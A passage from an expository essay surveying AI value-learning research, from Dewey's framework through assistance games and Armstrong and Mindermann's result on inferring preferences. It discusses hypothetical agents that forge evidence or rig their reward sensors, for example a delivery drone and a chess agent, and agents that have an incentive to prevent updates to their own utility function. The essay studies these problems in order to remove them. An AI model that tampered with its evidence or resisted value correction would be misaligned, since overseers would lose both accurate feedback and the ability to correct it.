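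In Dewey's proposal, the designer still has to supply the candidate utility functions and the rule *P*(*u* | *h*) for what counts as evidence about them, and many of the problems start with that rule. Potapov and Rodionov complained that Dewey offered a general framework without the technical details that would make it safe.

### When the agent can choose its own evidence

Suppose the drone trusts whatever note is on the customer's account at the time of delivery. The note reads "home", which is a long flight away, but the drone can replace the note with a forgery.

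| Plan | Score if "work" is the goal | Score if "home" is the goal | Note at delivery | Value to the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to the house | 0 | 0.8 | home | 0.8 |
| Deliver to the office | 1 | 0.1 | home | 0.1 |
| Forge the note, then deliver to the office late | 0.9 | 0 | work | 0.9 |

The drone forges the note. Delivering to the office without the forgery would have scored higher on both utility functions (1 instead of 0.9, and 0.1 instead of 0). *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that if an agent maximises the reward function it expects to end up with, and can influence which one that is, it can knowingly do worse according to every candidate reward function it started with.

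*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a related problem, in which an agent's present values bias how it learns new ones, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids this bias.

A drone that treated the note as evidence of what the customer wants, and remembered forging it, would learn nothing from the forgery. But the designer would need a rule for distinguishing genuine evidence from forgeries in a world the designer may know little about.

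### Learning people's values before acting

Learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows human values. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) addresses this problem by dividing the work between an actor and an observer, which can't forge anything because it can't act.

The observer watches people deal with a large number of safe, roughly human-level AI systems, which do all the acting and talking. It then reports the program that best explains what it saw, with a penalty for length. It finishes watching before it starts calculating, so its report can't affect its evidence, and it makes no predictions about what people will do with the report. Hibbard proves that it will report accurately and do nothing else. The proof is convincing, but the design depends on the large assumption that safe human-level systems are already available.

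The actor uses the observer's model to judge possible futures. It lets a simulated version of each person explore a future and rate it from 0 to 1, then averages the ratings after applying a curve that gives more weight to gains for the worst off. With a square-root curve, for example, raising a person's rating by 0.12 counts for 0.2 if it starts at 0.04, but only about 0.07 if it starts at 0.64.

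Hibbard also closes two loopholes. The ratings come from people as they were when the actor started, so the actor gains nothing by altering people until they are easy to please. The actor also counts only people who were alive at the start, so it has no reason to create a lot of contented new people.

Potapov and Rodionov objected that an agent's life can't be divided into a time for learning and a time for acting, because people born later will have values the agent didn't observe while learning. They also thought separating the two was an unnecessary precaution, because an infant AI can't form dangerous plans until its model of the world is good enough to express them.

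Hibbard partly anticipated this objection. In the 2012 paper, the actor relearns its model from time to time. Hibbard suggested that it also update its list of people and its utility function, but warned that this carried risks. Looking back in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) described periodic relearning of people's values as part of the design. The objection therefore applies to an actor that stops learning, but not to the version Hibbard preferred.

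Relearning creates its own problem, however. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent whose utility function will change has a reason to prevent the change. By its current standards, its future self will pursue the wrong goal. In the extreme case, it would remove its own ability to learn. Hibbard builds the updates into the definition of the actor, so they happen whether or not the actor approves, but this doesn't seem to remove the actor's reason to get around them.

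The claim about infant AI is plausible for a weak enough agent. It becomes a safety argument only if the agent's values improve at least as fast as its abilities, and nothing in the 2013 paper guarantees that.

### Rewards that only start the process

Potapov and Rodionov wanted an agent's values and its model of the world to develop together. Sutton and Barto had written that the only purpose of estimating values is to get more reward. Potapov and Rodionov reversed this, claiming that the only purpose of rewards is to "bootstrap value learning". In their view, the agent should ultimately care about the state of the world.

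AIXI can't easily value states of the world, because each of its hypotheses is one long program with no part labelled "happy person". Potapov and Rodionov therefore have the agent split its experience into pieces and look for a common way to describe them. A scanned book is a good comparison. Listing every dot of ink on every page takes an enormous number of bits, but a program that knows the shapes of the letters can redraw each page from its text. The agent looks for the program *S* and the descriptions *q*<sub>i</sub> that make the total length

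$$\ell(S)+\sum_i \ell(q_i)$$

as small as possible. The descriptions then serve as states. The agent can repeat the process on the descriptions themselves, as a reader goes from letters to words and from words to sentences, and so arrive at more and more general states.

The agent learns values at the same levels, from the bottom up. It begins by maximising plain rewards and learns which simple states lead to them. It then fixes the values of those states and uses them as rewards for learning about the states one level up. A teacher can then correct the agent by putting it in a state it already dislikes, without changing its reward signal. Potapov and Rodionov compare this to bringing up children, whom adults teach largely by appealing to what the children already care about. They admit they can't prove the method is safe.

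*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) suggests that human values work much like this. It describes a value as a concept that covers situations in which a person was rewarded, and which the person comes to value for their own sake. As support, Sotala cites an agent that DeepMind trained on Atari games. The agent's internal map of *Space Invaders* placed equally promising screens close together, even when they looked different. This is decent evidence that learners group situations by value, but it doesn't show that they start to care about the groups apart from the reward.

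### An experiment with a dangerous state

Potapov and Rodionov tested a far simpler version of the idea. A learner passes through ten levels of five states each, then starts again. Each move gives a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1, which represents bodily pleasure and pain. One of the five states on the last level allows only a dangerous action, so the learner has to avoid that state. The somatic rewards don't reflect the danger, but for a time a teacher adds a "social" reward of −100 whenever the learner takes the dangerous action.

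When the teacher stops, the experimenters draw a new set of somatic rewards, so the learner has to keep learning instead of repeating its old route.

The learner uses SARSA, a standard method that keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from each action *a* in each state *s*. An ordinary learner goes on updating *Q* with the rewards it still gets and so forgets the lesson. The modified learner saves a copy, *Q*′, when the lessons end, and from then on acts as if its reward were

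$$r_t+(1-\gamma)\,\gamma_m\,Q'(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount γ is used to scale *Q*′, a total over many future steps, to match *r*, which covers only one. If γ is 0.9, a remembered total of −50 lowers the reward for the step by 5. The designer can adjust how much remembered totals count by changing the factor γ<sub>m</sub>, which is 1 in this example.

Potapov and Rodionov ran this in many randomly generated worlds of three types and measured how often each learner made the dangerous choice:

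| Type of world | Ordinary learner, teacher gone | Learner with saved values, teacher gone | Learner whose teacher never left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions have certain outcomes | 30.2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Actions have random outcomes | 78.4% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| Random outcomes, always to a nearby state | 60.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

Saving the values worked about as well as keeping the teacher. The ordinary learners' results are harder to interpret. Each trip ends in one of five states, so a learner that ignored the danger should reach the dangerous state on about a fifth of its trips. Something other than indifference may have led the ordinary learners there, and the benefit of saved values could be smaller in another set-up.

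The saved table also mixes the teacher's lesson with the old somatic rewards, which no longer apply. A penalty of −100 far outweighs rewards between 0 and 1, but a milder lesson might not. The paper also argues that valuing states will stop an agent from seizing its reward channel, but these worlds can't test that claim because they contain no reward channel the agent could seize.

The biggest problem for the argument about survival is that the danger wasn't deadly. The learner could reach the dangerous state, receive its reward of −100 and start again. It had to do this at least twice, because SARSA lowers its estimate for the dangerous action on the first visit, and that lower estimate reaches the move that led there only on a later visit. A deadly state would have killed the learner before it learned to avoid it. A teacher could instead punish the learner for approaching the state, as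 in the training proposed for the anvil robot, but the teacher would already have to know about the danger.

The experiment also assumes that the teacher is right. If the teacher had mistakenly punished a harmless action, the learner would have kept avoiding it after the teacher left. The learner never changes *Q*′ after saving it, so it still ends up with a fixed value function, which it gets later in life and from a teacher instead of a designer.

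### Working out what someone else wants

Potapov and Rodionov didn't want people to have to supervise an agent's values forever, so they also looked for a way for the agent to discover other people's values by itself. They start with what they call "ethical bias", a form of the cognitive bias proposed in 2012. It makes hypotheses about other agents shorter.

An agent with this bias first has to notice that another agent exists. Suppose a door is sometimes open and sometimes shut, for no reason the learner can see, so recording its state takes one bit per step. A model that includes another agent who opens and shuts the door might need 5,000 extra bits to write down but predict the door almost perfectly. After a little over 5,000 steps, this model describes everything the learner has seen in fewer bits, and a universal agent will start to favour it.

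In simulations with two agents, the model that included the second agent was longer at first but after a while became shorter than the one without it, whether or not the world itself was random. But Potapov and Rodionov wrote both models themselves and didn't address how to find them. They also didn't compare models that ascribed different values to the other agent. They note that an agent with completely settled habits is hard to detect because it becomes indistinguishable from the rest of the world. Their simulated agent's occasional random actions made it easier to detect.

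In the last experiment, the learner tries to help an "adult" agent whose actions, state and rewards it can't see. In a given situation, it repeats one action for some time and counts how often the situation recurs, then does the same with another action. If the situation recurs more often after one action, the learner takes this as a sign that the adult likes that action, and adds its estimate of the adult's preference to its own reward. The adult earned least when the learner pursued only its own somatic reward. When the learner used its estimates, the adult earned almost as much as when the learner received the adult's rewards directly.

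This is a good result for such a crude method, but it depends on the adult being free to go where it likes. The method would badly misjudge the wishes of a prisoner, who spends a great deal of time in a cell without wanting to be there. (Inferring values from behaviour has deeper limits too.) The method also requires the learner to try each action repeatedly to see how the adult responds, which is dangerous if one of those actions is stepping off a cliff.

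Potapov and Rodionov assumed that the other agents have perfect values. They ended with questions they couldn't answer, including what should count as an agent and how to combine the values of several agents. They also wondered whether their agent might decide that the universe is best described as an agent, and adopt its goals.

### Removing the reason to tamper

Everitt and Hutter address the problem of forged evidence with value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They distinguish the reward a judge gives from the reward the agent receives through its sensor, since the agent may have tampered with the sensor.

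For each state *s* it might reach, the agent makes two predictions. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that its sensor will report the reward *r*, with any tampering taken into account. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that an honest judge would give *r*, according to the agent's current beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that could result:

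$$B(s\mid a)>0\;\Rightarrow\;B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every } r$$

In one of their examples, a chess agent can stay in a neutral position or lose on purpose. It has two candidate utility functions, and both score the neutral position as 0. The correct one has probability 2/3 and scores a loss as −1, while the other has probability 1/3 and scores a loss as 1. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. Only the wrong function scores a loss as 1, so the agent becomes certain that this function is correct and counts its loss as a complete success.

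This plan fails the restriction's test because the agent is certain that its sensor would report 1, but thinks an honest judge would give a loss a 1 only one time in three. The agent is still allowed to lose without tampering, but losing that way has an expected value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so it prefers the neutral position.

They prove that, for every action the test allows, the agent's formula reduces to

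$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent therefore judges each plan by its present beliefs about the utility function and can't expect to gain by steering those beliefs. It can still learn from what it observes. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

With this approach, the designer doesn't have to list every way to tamper with a sensor. In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-seeker always chose a rigged sensor, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only sensors that weren't rigged. A sensor stuck at 0 still passes the test in any state where every candidate utility function also gives 0, but the agent has nothing to gain from such a sensor.

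The guarantee requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and the designer to supply suitable candidate utility functions and probabilities for them. Everitt and Hutter only sketch how to arrange this. The proof is also limited to an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Such an agent never uses what it has learned, so the theorem shows that it has no reason to corrupt its evidence, but not that it would end up with good values after a long life. Everitt and Hutter left longer lives to future work.

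### Learning values as a game for two

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues include the teacher in the mathematical model. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot shouldn't simply adopt that function as its own. If it sees a person making coffee every morning, it should learn to bring the person coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

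"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes value learning as a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. Both players receive the human's reward. The robot's goal is therefore fixed from the start as "whatever is good for this human", but it has to learn what that is. Nobody needs to instruct the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both get more reward if they do.

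In their example, the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that the human values both kinds almost equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

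A robot that assumes people always act as if it weren't there will misread anyone who is trying to teach it. Assuming that people are perfectly rational can also hinder learning. In simulations, a robot learned best when it expected its teacher to make some mistakes, because many reward functions lead to the same perfect behaviour.

To find the pair of strategies that earns the human the most, the robot needs to track only the present situation and its current beliefs about θ. This makes the problem much easier than most of its kind, though still very hard. It also assumes that the human knows θ, that θ stays the same, and that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance.

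Researchers had been able to solve such games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup>. Its assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. It predicts both the finished house and the person's next actions, then searches ahead for useful moves. With a simulated builder, it completed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real people rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant that imitated experts. When someone broke a block because a wall was too high, the assistant could work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

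The assistant's success depended on a good model of how people build, which Laidlaw and colleagues based on recordings of five people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how badly a poor model can turn out. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes. If the human wants shape A, the next block has to go on the side. For shape B, the side and the top are equally good. The robot starts with a probability of 0.3 for A, and the human puts a block on the side. A robot that assumes the human is acting alone raises this probability to

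$$\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times 0.5}\approx 0.46$$

This is still below one half, so the robot finishes shape B. It does the same if the human puts the block on top instead, so the human has no move that will get what they want, even though they know exactly what that is.

If the robot instead assumes that the human chooses moves partly to communicate, it can reason that someone who wanted B would have used the top, because a block on the side might suggest A. After seeing one block on the side, the robot can therefore conclude that the human wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where each goal has an action that can distinguish it from the others. In such games, the human can correct the robot however wrong its initial beliefs are.

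*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant helping a human whose preferences can change from round to round. The assistant sees what the human does and how much reward the pair receives, but not what the human wanted. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for this setting. In the long run, the pair earns on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false. After a million rounds, the average shortfall from this 63% is about 3% of the maximum reward, ignoring constants and logarithms.

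The guarantee also requires the human to follow a particular learning method. It assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round, so nothing the assistant does can change what the human will want later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited without this assumption. An assistant that someone uses every day for years would probably violate it.

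## Does value learning remove the need for built-in values?

An agent built to Dewey's design can change what it pursues, but only according to a fixed rule, *P*(*u* | *h*). This rule determines, before the agent's first step, how much every possible experience will count in favour of each candidate utility function. One could therefore object that the designer has still fixed the agent's values by fixing the rule for learning them.

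A formula makes the objection exact. For each complete history *h*, take the scores that the candidates give it and average them, using the probabilities the agent would have after living through *h*:

$$U(h)=\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

*U* never changes, because the candidates and the rule never change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines this function and shows that an agent which maximises it behaves just like the value learner. For instance, the drone that phoned its customer acts like a drone that has no doubts and whose designer gave it a very long table of scores. In that table, "customer said home, sandwich reached home slightly cold" scores 0.9 and "customer said home, sandwich reached the office" scores 0. So a value learner also has the kind of fixed objective that Potapov and colleagues complained about.

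### How much does the designer still have to know?

A rule for learning values can be easier to write than the values themselves. A designer who fixes the destinations of a courier company's drone for 1,000 customers has to find every address and correct the list whenever someone moves. The rule "deliver wherever the customer asks" is a single sentence and also covers future customers. However, a mistake in the rule can affect every customer, rather than just the one whose address is wrong.

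An example from the *Pitfalls* paper shows how much the wording matters. A robot stands between a pile of money and a stethoscope. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 if the robot's proper career is banking, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if it is medicine. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The robot's father is one square away and its mother is two squares away, and either parent will tell it which career is right.

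One version of the robot follows the rule "the right career is whatever the first parent I ask tells me", and treats the careers as equally likely to be right until it asks. Another follows the rule "the right career is whatever my mother would tell me". The table gives their average scores if the mother's answer is correct.

| What the robot knows | "First parent I ask" | "What my mother would say" |
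|---|---|---|
| Both parents would say medicine | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother would say banking, father medicine | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the robot with the "first parent" rule knows what it would hear, so it avoids both parents. Until it asks, banking counts as half right under its rule, so it values taking the money at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking would leave it with less than 1. Armstrong described this bias, in which an agent's present values affect how it learns new ones.

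In the second case, the same robot walks to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its rule counts only answers it has received. In the third, it asks its father because he is closer, though its mother would have disagreed with his answer half the time.

Neither rule contains any information about banking or medicine, so the reply to the objection is right that a designer can leave the choice of career open. The "mother" rule works better because her answer is a fact that the robot can discover but not change. To write such a rule, the designer has to know where good evidence about values comes from and how the agent might interfere with it. The *Pitfalls* paper acknowledges that much must be "sorted out rigorously in advance", including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. It also warns that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running,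 the agent will almost certainly be able to steer that process.

The designer could let the agent learn its rule for learning values too, but would then need a rule for learning that rule. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under broad conditions an agent gains expected utility by pausing to refine its values. Such an agent might not need a separate instruction to keep learning, but it would still need a criterion for which changes to its values count as refinements.

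### Three explanations of one lunch

An agent that has watched someone for so long that it can predict what they would do in any situation still can't work out what they want without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Suppose a reward function *R* represents what a person wants, and a planner *p* turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together, *R* and *p* produce the person's behaviour, π = *p*(*R*), which is all the agent can see.

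Suppose Maria always orders cake at lunch and never fruit. At least three combinations of goals and planning fit her behaviour:

| What Maria wants | How she chooses | What a helpful agent would bring her |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | She picks what she wants most | Cake |
| Fruit | She picks what she wants least | Fruit |
| Nothing | She orders cake out of habit | It makes no difference |

Most people would probably prefer a fourth explanation, that Maria likes cake but also cares about her health, and sometimes gives in to temptation. But her behaviour alone doesn't favour this explanation over the other three.

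The reversed explanation is available for anyone. Let −*p* be a planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Reversing the rewards as well then cancels the change:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

Watching Maria in more restaurants doesn't help, because all these explanations predict the same order in any given restaurant. The mistake could also be very serious. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does for Maria, it falls short under some possible goal at least half as badly as any agent could.

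### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A universal agent's preference for shorter hypotheses isn't enough to pick out the right explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Maria's behaviour is a million bits long. Any combination of goals and planning that fits her also reproduces her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than that. The "no goals" explanation consists of the same program plus a few bits to say that she wants nothing, so it is close to the shortest possible. The other two explanations in the table need only a few bits more. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

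The sensible explanation also has to specify which of Maria's choices are mistakes, and how bad they are. If that takes 1,000 extra bits, the explanation's weight is multiplied by 2<sup>−1000</sup>. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details are complicated. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational.

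They call this last step a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Their evidence suggests that the sensible explanation is long, but the argument requires it to be longer than the shortest program for Maria's behaviour. That program might itself simulate desires and temptations, in which case the sensible explanation would be only slightly longer.

The reversed explanation would remain a problem even then, because how strongly a simplicity prior favours the sensible explanation depends on the programming language. If the two minus signs took 10 bits, the prior would favour the sensible explanation over its reverse by about 1,000 to 1. In a language where "pick the worst" is a basic command and "pick the best" is not, the prior could favour the reverse, and nothing Maria does would correct it.

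A similar argument seems to apply to physics. One could explain the history of the universe with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. This does no harm if one only wants predictions, because every explanation that fits the whole history gives the same ones. But an agent that wants to help Maria has to satisfy her goals without copying her mistakes, so it needs to tell them apart.

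Looking inside someone's head might help an agent learn what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The agent could tell which by examining the program that produces her decision, but only if it knows what each part represents, and the same problem arises in reading a brain.

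### Which assumptions help?

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually assume that people choose well, apart from some random errors. This rules out the reversed Maria, but some ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two reward functions *r* and *r*′ then produce the same behaviour exactly when they are related by

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Phi(s')\bigr]-\Phi(s)$$

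Here β is the discount, *s*′ is the next situation, and Φ can assign any number to each situation. Suppose someone presses a button that opens the door to a warm room, and β is 0.9. Their behavior fits either a reward of 1 for reaching the room or a reward of 0.9 for pressing the button.

The difference often doesn't matter, because an agent that only needs to know the best way to act can use any reward function that leads to the same best policies (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). It does matter if the agent moves to a house where the button only rings a bell. Watching the person in both houses would settle the question, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. But this works only if the agent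 already knows how people turn their goals into actions.

An agent's knowledge of human irrationality doesn't have to be perfect. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a robot that knew only the type of a person's irrationality inferred their goals much better than one that assumed random errors. A person's mistakes can even help reveal how strong their preferences are. Someone who never errs will choose tea over coffee every time, whether the preference is slight or strong. Someone who errs more often when less is at stake might choose tea 55% of the time if the preference is slight and 95% of the time if it is strong.

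The preferences of people who are still learning are harder to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if an agent knows only that someone's average shortfall goes to zero as they learn, it can in general infer their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others.

Similar problems arise when people choose between two options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a choice as depending on how much better one option is, how much attention the person pays, and which option they would pick by default. Suppose someone chooses the first of two answers 73% of the time. They may slightly prefer it, they may prefer the second answer but have a strong habit of picking the first, or they may not be reading the answers at all. The paper proves that a larger model, a Bayesian prior or more data of the same kind can't by itself distinguish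 between these explanations.

### A prior that never washes out

A universal value learner also needs a prior over environments. For prediction, the choice of prior changes the guarantees only by constants, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that this also holds on average for trained approximations of Solomonoff's method.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows that acting is different. To construct it, start with an ordinary universal prior over environments, ξ, and any computable policy, such as sitting in a chair all day. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent sits, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it gets up. The new prior combines the two:

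$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new prior is universal because ξ is. While the agent sits, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so if ε is 0.01, the agent stays 99% sure that getting up would end all reward. Values lie between 0 and 1, so it thinks getting up is worth less than 0.01. If it expects sitting to be worth 0.02, it will stay in the chair, even if getting up would actually be worth nearly 1.

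This is consistent with the guarantees for prediction. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that Solomonoff's error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large for any particular sequence. The agent in the chair may also predict its own life accurately, because it never tries the actions it is wrong about.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps. The prior uses a universal machine that starts every program with one extra bit for each step of the agent's life. Suppose there are two actions, left and right. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps them before passing the action to the rest of the program. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent expects the same results whichever action it takes, and every policy is optimal.

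A designer who allows only machines that can easily imitate an ordinary one may still end up with such a prior. With ε at 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. For the ordinary machine to imitate that one takes roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, and "sit in the chair" is a short policy. The designer would also have to decide which machine is ordinary.

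There are some exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by the threat of a terrible future, so it can still learn to predict sequences. A Bayesian agent also does well in the long run if every mistake can be undone, it can always see its full situation, and it looks further and further ahead. Forced exploration can remove the effect of the prior on average, but it exposes the agent to the same dangers that any thorough explorer faces.

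The dogmatic prior also makes an agent's beliefs hard to distinguish from its values. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy of an agent with a fixed lifetime, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one. A designer who wanted an agent to sit in a chair could therefore either reward it for sitting or make it believe that getting up would be disastrous, and someone who watched it sit couldn't tell which the designer had done.

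### Do learned values still need bias?

In 2012, Potapov and colleagues presented strong bias and learned values as alternatives. They also suspected that an unbiased agent might be unable to learn values from society, but they didn't explain why.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives a reason to think that value learning still needs built-in assumptions. An unbiased agent that lives among people can learn to predict what they will praise, regret and punish, because its mistakes rule out the wrong hypotheses. But no observation rules out the hypothesis that people hate everything they pursue. If Maria says she wishes she ate less cake, the agent learns only that she says such things. To treat her remark as evidence of what she wants, it must also assume that people are usually fairly honest and accurate about their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative.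 They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

Even if AIXI knew exactly what Maria wants, it might use that knowledge only to get more reward out of her. A designer who wants the agent to help her has to build in that goal as well.

Learning values from people therefore requires some bias about what counts as evidence, but that bias doesn't have to include the values themselves. A year later, Potapov and Rodionov combined bias and learning by giving their agent a built-in readiness to notice other agents and then letting it learn what those agents valued. An agent that is alone has nobody to learn from, so it has to rely much more on bias.

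Nobody knows how much bias is enough. A designer could exclude the three explanations in Maria's table by hand, but others would remain. For example, she might act purely from habit on weekdays and get exactly what she wants at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions would let an agent infer the rest from data, but they haven't found one.

### Could an agent do without a value function?

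*Beyond Rewards and Values*, a forum post, proposes an agent called Algorithmic Common Intelligence, which has no rewards or utility function and continues to act as it has in the past. The agent keeps a record of everything it has perceived and done, considers the policies that could have produced the record, and gives more weight to shorter ones. It then chooses its next action at random according to those weights. If policies with 80% of the weight would turn left, the agent turns left with 80% probability.

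An agent that learned from Maria in this way would order cake without having to know whether she liked it. It avoids having to separate her goals from her mistakes, but only because it copies both. If it learned from a driver who brakes too late 1% of the time, it would probably brake too late about as often. To drive better than its teacher, it would need to know which of the teacher's actions were mistakes.

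The agent also needs a record of good behaviour. For animals, the post takes this record from evolution, arguing that everything a living animal and its ancestors did must have been right, or the animal wouldn't be here. But some travellers survive 20 crossings of the road that kills one in ten, and by this standard all of those crossings were right.

People have to provide the examples that a machine learns from. In the post's main illustration, a person operates a robot that makes paperclips, and the robot buys its materials or extracts them legally. From a record of this operation, the agent learns to make paperclips, protect itself and obey the law, without treating any of these as its ultimate goal. This may well be easier than writing a utility function, but the operator's values still determine what the agent learns. The post assumes that the operator is virtuous.

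Even a virtuous operator can't provide examples of everything. The post points out that an agent might learn to avoid punishment instead of to obey the law. The two policies produce the same record until the agent is clever enough to avoid getting caught. Until then, the policy with the shorter program gets more weight, and which program is shorter depends on the choice of universal machine.

The post's solution is for people to review the agent's behaviour periodically and keep only the right actions as examples. The reviews have to be frequent enough that people can still safely turn the agent off, and they work only if people can tell which actions are right. If the agent invented tiny machines that made paperclips faster but also transformed society, there might be no definite answer about whether this was right, according to the post, and people would have to choose which future they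 wanted.
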